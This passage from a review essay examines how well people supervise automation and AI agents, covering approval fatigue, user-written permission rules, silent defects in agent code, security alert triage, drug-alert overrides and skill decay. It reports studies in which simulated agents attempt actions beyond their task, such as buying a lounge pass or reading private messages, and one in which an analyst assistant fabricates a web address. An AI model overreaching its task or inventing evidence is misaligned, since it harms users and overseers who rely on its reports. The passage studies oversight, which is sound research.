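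Thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% of answers in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. Their frequency did not differ reliably between the two sessions, although participants trusted the worse autopilot less and found supervising it more demanding. Time on the task seems to have mattered more than the autopilot's reliability. But 16 people are too few to rule out a modest effect of reliability, and an autopilot that makes five mistakes in under an hour is very different from one that has worked for months. Gouraud and colleagues measured attention and trust, but not whether participants could predict which manoeuvres the autopilot would get wrong.

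*The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover all the results and that several causes often operate together. This is reasonable, but a set of theories that can explain either a decline or its absence does little to help predict what will happen in a particular control room.

### Sleep loss

Researchers often study sleep loss with the *psychomotor vigilance task*. A timer starts at unpredictable moments, and the person presses a key as soon as they see it. A response time of half a second or longer usually counts as a lapse. *The vigilance decrement* reports moderate to large effects after partial or total sleep loss, even in three-minute tests.

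The test suits this research because it requires no choice between responses and almost no learning, but for the same reason researchers can learn little from it about overriding advice. A half-second delay could matter to someone watching a car's automatic steering but not to an analyst with ten minutes for a ticket. The analyst needs to know how much worse their judgment has become. In the worked example in the theory section, a fall in the reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 75% was enough to make overriding a mistake, and reaction times cannot show whether a night without sleep causes such a fall. Tired people who know they are tired might even check more carefully.

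### Repeated approvals

An AI agent that waits for permission asks directly whether to go ahead, so no one has to watch a screen for a rare flash. The main worry is approval fatigue.

The test that Anthropic commissioned comes closest to a direct experiment on this. Testers blocked a smaller share of the planted dangerous commands later in a session. They may have stopped reading, read the commands but grown reluctant to interrupt, or learned from all the safe commands that danger was unlikely. As in the clock test, telling these explanations apart would also require knowing the share of safe commands they refused at each stage.

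*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who review code written by AI agents, has a similar difficulty. It reports that reviewers came to approve more of the code and wrote 28% fewer comments on it, and that those whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The study interprets this as a sign of habituation, because someone who had simply learned to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as deeply. That argument is weak, since a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent also has good reason to check it less, and better code needs fewer comments. The study is observational, and it acknowledges that some of the reduction may be rational.

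Some bad approvals have causes other than fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine whatever the script contains, so even an alert user cannot judge it from the prompt alone. The analysis covered only reported problems, so it cannot show how often people approved similar prompts safely.

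In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners about their understanding of agents, interviewing 18 and surveying 115. Participants said they understood agents mainly through what they could see and review, such as changes to files, and were less sure what agents did out of view. They also described clicking through familiar prompts. These are self-reports, and the researchers did not test whether people who felt they understood an agent were better at refusing its mistakes.

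### Approving what the rules left open

Instead of approving everything, users can decide in advance what to allow. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of controlling an AI assistant. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks. Every prompt described the action in plain language, which made it much easier to judge than a technical command.

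One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, an AI reviewer allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. Participants in the third group first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing whether the assistant could always act, should ask or should never act.

| | Approved each action | AI reviewer first | Own rules first |
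|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

Participants who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. Of the 245 overreaching actions this group faced, the rules blocked 31 and let 15 run automatically. The other 199 went to the participants, who approved 133. Participants had therefore personally approved 90% of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

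Approval rates alone are not a fair comparison, because people with a "never" rule did not see those prompts. But the difference remains when every action is counted, including those the rules settled. By that count, 60% of overreaching actions ran when people wrote rules, compared with 40% when they approved each action. After adjustment, writing rules reduced blocking by 20 percentage points compared with approving each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference between writing rules and using the AI reviewer was less certain, and was not statistically significant after a stricter correction for multiple comparisons.

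Yan could not establish why this happened. Participants may have assumed that anything reaching them had already passed their own rules. The number of prompts probably does not explain it, since the group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreaching actions. However, the study took about 11 minutes on average, so it cannot rule out approval fatigue after hours of prompts.

The study measured willingness to object, but objecting may not always have been right, since an action outside the assigned task may still be welcome. For example, 30 of the 34 people asked to approve each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which is unlikely to do much harm. Stronger evidence comes from 56 cases in which a participant had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a particular action, but had a rule that told it to ask. Participants approved the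 action in 24 of these cases. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but they weren't asked why. They also had little reason to refuse, because no real money or messages were at stake.

Another weakness is that Yan added participants to the group with rules after the original random assignment had ended. The result was similar among the 94 people from the original sample, although only 16 of them had written rules. Participants also rated how well they understood the assistant. These ratings did not differ reliably between the groups, and they could not show whether anyone had learned which actions to expect.

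### Silent defects after a visible failure

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what reviewers did between receiving an agent's work and accepting it. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python used a coding agent for six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a visible failure and one with a *silent defect*, an error that the automatic tests did not catch. The researchers told participants that a program could pass these tests without meeting every requirement.

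Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result. These counts show that they rarely accepted a program without any checking of their own.

| What participants did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 of 71 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
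| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a check aimed at a particular risk. They never ran such a check for 29 of the 43 defects that remained. One billing program, for instance, ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, but rerunning the supplied example could not. In five cases participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it, much like the life-support students who opened the right readings and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

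More often, though, the problem was knowing what to test. Of these experiments, this one came closest to measuring understanding, but only of the program and its requirements. Python beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test whether participants knew what kinds of mistakes the agent tended to make, and six tasks with planted defects could have taught them little about that.

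Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a silent defect. After failing to fix one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they did not, although finding and repairing a defect itself takes time. In the second round, participants made additional checks about as often as before but fixed 51% of the defects, up from 28%. They had seen their first-round results in between, and one concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". People reviewing a real agent's work have no such assurance that another defect is coming.

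A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for only a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, which varied widely. They call it suggestive because only six people had the intervening task.

The published counts also disagree by one. Elsewhere the paper gives a success rate of 40% for the 35 defects that came after a visible failure, which is 14 successes rather than 13. The result of one of its significance tests fits 13 successes out of 24 better than 12, so the missing success probably belongs to the first group, which would make the contrast a little stronger.

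A brief boost in attention does not fully explain the results. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in its round, participants fixed it in 14 of 36 cases (39%). If the failure had made them more careful only briefly, their success rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 1 in 11. One correct program may have reassured participants more than the earlier failure had worried them, but with six people in the group, chance is at least as good an explanation.

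## Field studies of alert queues in security teams and hospitals

People who review alerts at work don't know when the next real problem will come, and most of what they see is harmless. Some field studies record how they respond, such as the decisions they make and the reports they file. Others use interviews and surveys, which capture what reviewers believe they do.

### What analysts know that the alert leaves out

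Most security operations centres use a program that collects logs and warnings from across a network and raises an alert when they match a rule. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners about these alerts and then interviewed 21 in seven centres, five of them in the UK. The figure in the title is one analyst's estimate. Survey respondents gave very different figures. One found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200.

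Interviewees also used "false positive" for two things. In a false alarm, nothing relevant to security has happened. In a *benign trigger*, the rule has correctly matched its pattern, but the activity is legitimate or the organisation has chosen to accept it. For example, one set of rules reports outdated versions of Java, which many companies still run. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most supposed false positives to benign triggers. If they are right, more accurate pattern matching would leave most of the queue in place. The distinction may also help explain why *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that practitioners did not consider false positives a significant problem, whereas 14 of the 20 people in the later survey said their tools frequently produced them.

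Analysts often dismissed an alert because they knew something about the organisation that the detector did not use.

| What the analyst saw | The fact that explained it |
|---|---|
| An alarm for a database attack at every sale of a certain kind of table | The product's name matches a database command |
| No network traffic on a Friday | The customer's working week differs from the analyst's |
| A large flow of data to another company | The customer had recently bought that company |
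| A flood of network test messages | Colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling the analysts |

The analyst also needs to understand a little about how the detector works. To see why selling a table sets off an alarm, the analyst must know that the rule matches particular words regardless of context. The team can't switch the rule off, because it might also catch a real attack on the database.

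Analysts differ in how easily they can get these facts. In one in-house team, an analyst could ask the manager sitting a metre away. Analysts at outside firms depend on what the customer chooses to share, and some never see a diagram of the network they protect, because it is classified. Interviewees said that outside firms escalate a lot of doubtful alerts because they fear looking incompetent or being fined. A low dismissal rate at such a firm may therefore reflect its contracts more than its analysts' judgment.

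### Burnout and lost experience

*A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues, 2015) uses anthropological fieldwork to study why analysts burn out. The researchers spent six months in a corporate security operations centre, built a model from their field notes, and checked it against notes from a second centre at a university. Microsoft summarises the model's four human factors as skills, empowerment, creativity and growth. These can form a vicious circle in which managers give little freedom to analysts whose skills they doubt, so those analysts repeat the same procedures, learn little, and give managers no reason to change their minds.

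Some centres also judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which penalises anyone who investigates an unusual one. Field notes from two centres can show how this cycle works, but not how common it is or how many more alerts a burnt-out analyst gets wrong. A link between burnout and overriding is still plausible, because analysts who leave take their local knowledge with them. At the university where Banstola and colleagues tested the Companion, most analysts were students who worked 10 to 20 hours a week and stayed for one or two years.

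Vendor surveys have larger samples but provide weaker evidence. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports that Vectra, which sells threat-detection software, surveyed hundreds of security professionals. Respondents complained that false positives were causing burnout and letting real threats through. Vectra has a commercial interest in that answer, and respondents may have counted benign triggers as false positives.

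Independent surveys can have similar weaknesses. For *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, Boughton and Reid surveyed 58 security professionals, recruited mainly through LinkedIn. Of these, 84% said AI had helped filter out irrelevant alerts, 19% had a high degree of trust in its recommendations, and 57% had received no formal training in AI. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as AI, and nobody checked their answers against a log of alerts.

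### Right decisions without the right reasons

For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese gave twelve full-time analysts at one European security operations centre 30 minutes to judge six cases from their own organisation. The analysts used their normal tools but could not consult one another. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

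| Case | Right decision (of 12) | Right decision and right reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan by an internal security scanner | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that the firewall allows | 11 | 1 |
| Internal computer trying to contact an attacker's server | 9 | 5 |
| Routine Windows connection check | 9 | 2 |
| Unstable WiFi connection | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script on a computer | 10 | 4 |

Analysts made the right decision 60 times out of 72 (83%). Four of the six cases were false alarms, so calling every case false would have scored 67%. The analysts recognised the two real threats in 19 of 24 attempts, so they were not simply calling everything false. They were much worse at explaining their decisions. The paper's stated total is 22 correct explanations, but the figures in its table add up to 23.

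In the case of the developers' traffic, eleven analysts dismissed the alert but only one gave the actual reason, the widest such gap of any case. Some said the traffic just felt normal. Analysts often complained of missing information, though nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the organisation's database of machines. The three best performers had compared several log fields and looked machines up in that database. More confident or experienced analysts did not reliably give better explanations.

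Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly, and most analysts said they had too little time. The paper lists the Windows check as a false alarm, but a footnote describes it as a true one. Leaving that case out hardly changes the result, since analysts would have decided correctly 85% of the time and explained about 40% of those decisions.

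An analyst who makes the right decision for the wrong reason may get the next alert wrong. One of the weaker participants wrote, "action was prevented, it is OK". That may be enough reason to dismiss an alert when the attack comes from outside, as on the four Companion tickets where the firewall had already dropped the traffic. But when the firewall blocks a connection from an internal computer to an attacker's server, that computer may already be infected. An analyst who had learned only that blocked traffic is harmless would dismiss both kinds of alert.

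### What analysts changed in the Companion's drafts

Analysts outside the research team had access to the Companion only for the last four months of the study. Managers restricted it to experienced staff, and three of the six users handled 100 of the 108 tickets. Banstola and colleagues compared each draft with the report the analyst filed, which is firmer evidence than an interview. However, the researchers had built the tool themselves, and analysts chose whether to use it for each ticket.

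In the first four weeks, analysts used the Companion on only three tickets. They normally attached screenshots from the log and reputation services to their reports, and they would not accept the Companion's text summaries of the same results. One analyst insisted on repeating every query by hand. The researchers then made the software capture a screenshot of each lookup, and use grew until analysts ran almost half of the centre's tickets through it.

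The screenshots made checking quicker, because analysts could inspect a result without repeating the search. A screenshot is good evidence that the lookup took place, since the language model could write text but not make images. The lookup could still be irrelevant, though, and a screenshot of the malware sample behind the Companion's false verdict would also have been genuine. Analysts added their own screenshots on 51 tickets, which suggests that they often looked beyond what the draft supplied.

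They also treated the draft's evidence separately from its verdict. They reused at least some of the draft's text on 91% of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%. The published counts show which way they changed the other verdicts.

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst's verdict more serious | Analyst's verdict less serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | – |
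| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 2 | 26 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | – | 8 |

Analysts sometimes overruled the Companion when it raised a concern, but they accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless. But the study did not check them independently, so if the Companion had called a real intrusion benign and the analyst had accepted that, the study would have counted it as agreement.

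The researchers found one case in which the Companion made up a suspicious web address. The address was in neither the alert nor any search result, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from the genuine findings. The analyst exposed the fabrication by asking where the address had come from. Such questioning was uncommon, since analysts sent follow-up messages on only 17 tickets.

The study's estimate that the Companion saved 30% to 50% of analysts' time is also uncertain. For two of the three main users, the median time per ticket was below their own estimates for manual work. The third took a median of 20.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The timer kept running during interruptions, so it did not measure how long anyone spent examining the evidence.

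### Why practitioners worry about over-reliance

Many practitioners most fear a wrong benign verdict. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. They asked them to rate five risks: over-reliance, invented output, bias, data leaks and declining model performance over time. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost every interview. The interviewers had supplied the list, so the ratings do not show how many people would have named over-reliance unprompted.

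Participants attributed over-reliance mostly to human factors, including time pressure, exhaustion, inexperience and a weaker sense of responsibility for a shared decision. One manager predicted that people might skip a review because the model works well, then skip another, until the model was making decisions without anyone having agreed to that. Thurner and colleagues marked such predictions separately from claims based on experience. A few participants admitted that they don't always check a model's output, and others may have been reluctant to say so. The interviews are good evidence of what practitioners fear but cannot show how often it happens.

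One manager described, from experience, a model that lacked local knowledge and kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night matched the pattern. Anyone who knew the backup schedule could reject the alert. The same lack of local knowledge made the Companion uncertain about students' network tunnels.

The proposed remedies are less convincing. Most participants wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. But that would add harmless cases to the queue, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Many also wanted models to give reasons and sources. One engineer objected that a model's reasoning can sound right when its answer is wrong. Some thought only experts could reliably spot such errors, which conflicts with the common view that these tools help junior analysts most.

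### Overridden drug alerts in hospitals

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when an order may interact with another drug, exceed a safe dose or harm a patient with weak kidneys. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. In 2020, Poly, Islam and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of these decisions in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. For drug interaction warnings alone, that share ranged from 0% to 95%.

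These ranges are too wide to give a typical figure, but within them, doctors at a hospital with a lower override rate could make more mistaken overrides. If doctors at one hospital override 90% of alerts and 90% of those overrides are appropriate, they make 9 mistaken overrides per 100 alerts. If doctors at another hospital override 50% of alerts and 30% of those overrides are appropriate, they make 35 per 100 alerts.

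A high override rate can reflect good judgment, habit or poor alerts, and the share of overrides judged appropriate does not fully separate these causes. Suppose 90 of every 100 alerts are needless. A doctor who overrides 90 at random, without reading them, will on average dismiss 81 needless alerts and 9 important ones, so 90% of the overrides will be appropriate. A careful doctor might also override 90 but dismiss 88 needless alerts and only 2 important ones, so 98% will be appropriate. The difference is clearer among the 10 important alerts, of which the first doctor dismissed 9 and the second dismissed 2. Both doctors have a high override rate mainly because the alerts are poor.

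The reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts are also ambiguous. Two of the most common were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drugs before. A doctor who prescribes the drugs anyway but orders an extra blood test has acted on the warning, although the software records an override. A patient's past tolerance of the drugs can justify dismissing an alert. But a busy doctor may choose either reason because it is the quickest way to close the window.

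The reviewers who judged whether overrides were appropriate in these studies agreed well with one another. Their ratings could still be wrong, since reviewers may share the same assumptions. Judging that an override was reasonable is also different from determining whether it harmed the patient.

### Who learns whether the alert was right

In a security team, an analyst who escalates an alert often gets a response. The customer may reply that they already knew about the activity, and the analyst learns to recognise it. At one outside firm that Alahmadi and colleagues studied, staff reviewed past alarms with customers to find those that were only noise. An analyst who closes an alert usually hears nothing more. If the alert was real, the mistake may come to light only after a breach, when the analyst may have already left.

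In 2013, attackers used malware to steal card data from the retailer Target. Its new detection software flagged the malware, and a team in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Few mistaken dismissals have such public consequences, so in ordinary work analysts are corrected far more often for raising too many alerts than for dismissing too many. This feedback can make them more confident in a faulty rule of thumb.

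Hospital staff can observe the patient directly, and a blood test may reveal a problem within hours or days. But the doctor who overrode the alert may be off duty by then, and colleagues may attribute the harm to the illness. Harm can also be too rare to learn from. If ignoring a certain drug interaction injures one patient in 100, a doctor who ignores it 50 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing an injury, and could sincerely conclude that the alert is useless.

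Feedback can correct a reviewer's mental model only if it reaches the person who made the decision and explains what caused the alert. An analyst who is told only that an alert was false may learn to dismiss all similar alerts. One who is also told that a particular firewall rule allows developers' traffic can recognise the same situation later and notice when the traffic comes from somewhere else. Moosmann and colleagues gave their participants the results of the exercise, and some said they had learned something new, but the researchers did not test whether participants explained later alerts better.

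## Studies of skill and understanding after months or years of automation

Reviewers who get little feedback on single alerts may still learn from years of work with the same system. A nurse who has used one type of monitor for five years has had many chances to notice when its readings are unreliable, but may also have got out of the habit of feeling for a pulse. Over those years, the nurse's skill at the underlying task, knowledge of the automation and willingness to intervene can all change, though not necessarily together. A nurse whose skill has faded may intervene less because they know they are out of practice, or as often as before because they haven't noticed the decline.

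### Airline pilots' hands and heads

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, with 73% of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which navigates a route the crew enters beforehand. Each pilot flew parts of a flight with and without the automation. A second pilot carried out instructions but gave no advice.

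The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised using neither the autopilot nor the flight director, which shows the pilot which control movements to make. Yet when the 16 pilots flew an arrival without either, they went off course on just one of 48 assignments.

The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the computer, which none of them practised. They missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet. Casner told Inside Science that pilots navigating this way have to build a picture of where they are and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

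The researchers also secretly disabled the cockpit's failure warnings and introduced three instrument faults. Pilots also had more trouble with this kind of task, the one that most resembles overriding an alert. In two of the faults, only the pilot's own instrument was wrong, so comparing it with others in the cockpit would reveal the error. In the third, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

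Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, describe these results as major declines in cognitive skill. But the pilots took the test only once, so nobody knows how well they would have done earlier in their careers. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe provides better evidence of forgetting. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Control skills held up well, while memory for procedures and awareness of position got significantly worse.

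Those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline crews watch the automation navigate every working day, which might be enough practice if they follow closely. Casner and colleagues asked pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 7% when they flew without aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more while they used automation tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks. The researchers suggest that pilots keep these skills if they stay engaged. But the study had 16 pilots and no earlier scores, so it is equally possible that people who daydream more do worse on demanding tasks anyway.

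### The colonoscopy study and its critics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely discussed evidence that AI erodes skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

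The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

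Doctors worked both with and without AI in the later period, but the study had no comparison group that never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The size of the change also varied a great deal between centres in the published counts.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, with it switched off | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
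| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large drops at centres 1 and 3 could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by results closer to the average. That would explain why centre 3 had the largest drop, but not why no centre improved, unless the starting months had been unusually good overall.

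Another explanation is workload. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors may have found less because they were busier or more tired. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. This increase is weaker evidence of a heavier workload than it seems, because the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and many of the extra ones may have replaced screening work. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list.

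A change in who was examined seems more plausible. People from the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of patients. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. That difference could be chance, but a drop is what one would expect if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

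Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this change "skill reallocation". A doctor who expects the AI to point out growths may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń's team called their work hypothesis-generating and said that trials must still establish whether the effect is real.

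A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
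| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's rate differed reliably between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, where 1 means no change (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), which is below the Norwegian interval, so a loss of that size is unlikely in the Norwegian setting.

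Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish doctors may have been missing mainly the less serious growths, since their average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). A reviewer whose system fails one morning is closer to the Polish doctors' situation, having relied on the system the day before.

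The effect of AI on people who are still learning is even less certain. Macnamara and colleagues argue from theory that trainees who always have an AI assistant may never develop the skill they would need without it. They also suspect that experts may not notice their own decline, because their results with the AI remain good. However, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six doctors in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and report that those who trained with AI later had better quality measures than those who trained without it.

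None of these studies measured overriding directly. A doctor must be able to find adenomas without help to notice one the AI has missed. But the Polish and Norwegian studies did not test whether doctors knew what kinds of growth the AI tended to miss, or measure how often they rejected its false marks.

### Railway signallers who felt they understood the system

A study in working control rooms looked at what railway signallers knew about their automation and how willing they were to intervene. Signallers set the route each train takes through a network. In parts of the UK, Automated Route Setting (ARS) does most of this from the timetable, and signallers step in when they expect it to make a poor choice. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience.

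In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 signallers with at least five years' experience of automatic route setting (ARS), recording what they were doing every five seconds for 90 minutes. The signallers then rated 19 statements about the system. They spent between 1% and 19% of the observed time intervening. Much of this variation was between people at the same workstation and time of day, with nearly identical traffic.

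The researchers compared the eight signallers who intervened least, relative to others at their workstation, with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least trusted ARS more and gave higher ratings to their own understanding of how it worked and why it made its decisions.

This could be justified confidence, since a signaller who can predict ARS knows when it will cope and can leave it alone. The signallers as a group agreed that ARS performed well in normal running and strongly disagreed that it performed well during disruption, so they knew of at least one important weakness. Most observations took place in normal running, when signallers had less reason to step in.

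Other answers fit complacency better. Signallers who intervened less were also more inclined to feel certain that ARS would cope even when they had no reason to expect it to, and to agree that it gives explicit information about its intended actions. That second answer is hard to reconcile with Balfe and colleagues' own description of the system, though some signallers may have been thinking of what they could learn by querying it from the keyboard. It is still a reason to doubt that people who rated their understanding highly understood ARS better. Balfe and colleagues raise the possibility of complacency because signallers who spent more time on things other than signalling also reported more faith in the system's decisions. But every signaller kept monitoring, and none left the workstation for as long as three minutes.

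The differences may not be reliable either. The researchers made 57 comparisons between groups, on 19 statements for each of three activities. Nine were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. One signaller, observed twice at the same smoothly running workstation, intervened much more on one day than on the other, so a single 90-minute session is only a rough guide to how a signaller usually works.

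To tell whether signallers who claim to understand ARS well are justifiably confident or complacent, researchers would need to know which interventions were necessary. Once a signaller has intervened, nobody can see what ARS would have done, so researchers would have to rerun the same traffic in a simulator without the intervention and compare the delays. If their confidence is justified, these signallers should intervene less than others when ARS is about to choose well and at least as often when it is about to choose badly, whereas complacent signallers should intervene less in both situations.

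Researchers could also pause the simulator and ask signallers which train Automatic Route Setting (ARS) will send first. This would distinguish signallers who lack the knowledge to foresee a bad decision from those who foresee it but are unwilling to intervene.

### How a mental model goes out of date

A reviewer's understanding of a system can also become wrong without the reviewer forgetting anything. Suppose a security tool gives 100 verdicts a month from the text of alerts and another 100 from network logs. An analyst has learned to reject the text-based verdicts, 80% of which are wrong, and to accept the log-based ones, 2% of which are wrong. An update then cuts the error rate for text to 10% but introduces a fault that raises the rate for logs to 20%. The analyst carries on as before, and so now rejects 90 correct verdicts a month and accepts 20 wrong ones.

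| Per 200 verdicts | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts from the tool | 118 | 170 |
| Successful overrides | 80 | 10 |
| Mistaken overrides | 20 | 90 |
| Commission errors | 2 | 20 |
| Right final decisions | 178 | 90 |

The tool has improved, but the analyst and the tool together now perform slightly more than half as well as before. The override rate is 50% in both months, so a manager who tracked only that rate would see no change.

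The numbers are invented, and the claim that an analyst would keep the old rule is an inference. It rests partly on researchers' observation that analysts seldom hear what became of an alert after they dismissed it, so this analyst would have no way of knowing that the text-based verdicts had become reliable. The Lion Air crew is a documented case of people operating a changed system with an outdated understanding of it. They did not know about MCAS, which earlier versions of the 737 did not have. None of these studies measured how long reviewers take to notice a software change, or whether telling them about it is enough to correct their understanding.

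Filtering can distort a reviewer's mental model more gradually. For example, a filter might close the alerts it scores as harmless and send the rest to an analyst. At first it passes on eight of the ten real attacks in a month. Later the attackers change their methods, and it passes on only four of ten. Unless someone samples the closed alerts, the analyst sees only that the queue contains fewer attacks, and could conclude that the network has become safer when the filter is missing more attacks.

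The misses stay out of sight because of how the filter works. The analyst's conclusion is inferred, and so is any effect on later decisions, though people in the image-labelling experiments did miss more targets when targets were rarer. It is also an inference that an analyst who sees only filtered cases will gradually forget what ordinary traffic looks like.

### Following reviewers over time

None of these studies repeatedly tested alert reviewers over months on what they knew about their system. Balfe and colleagues studied people with years of experience, but questioned them only once and relied on their own ratings of how well they understood ARS. The colonoscopy studies compared doctors over time but measured only what the doctors detected. Banstola and colleagues recorded four months of analysts' decisions with the Companion but didn't test whether the analysts got better at predicting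 its mistakes.

A study that filled this gap would need to measure three things separately: reviewers' skill, their knowledge of the system and their willingness to object to it. Every few months, and after each major update, reviewers could judge some cases without the system and predict which of its verdicts on other cases were wrong. Researchers could also plant a few system errors in the reviewers' normal queue. If reviewers began to miss more of these errors, the unaided cases would show whether their skill had faded, and the predictions would show whether their understanding of the system was out of date. If both held up, inattention or reluctance to object would be likelier causes. Researchers would also have to follow the same individuals, not just compare yearly averages, because in a team that loses many analysts to burnout, the average could rise as the weaker ones left.

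## Training trials: what teaches people to reject wrong advice

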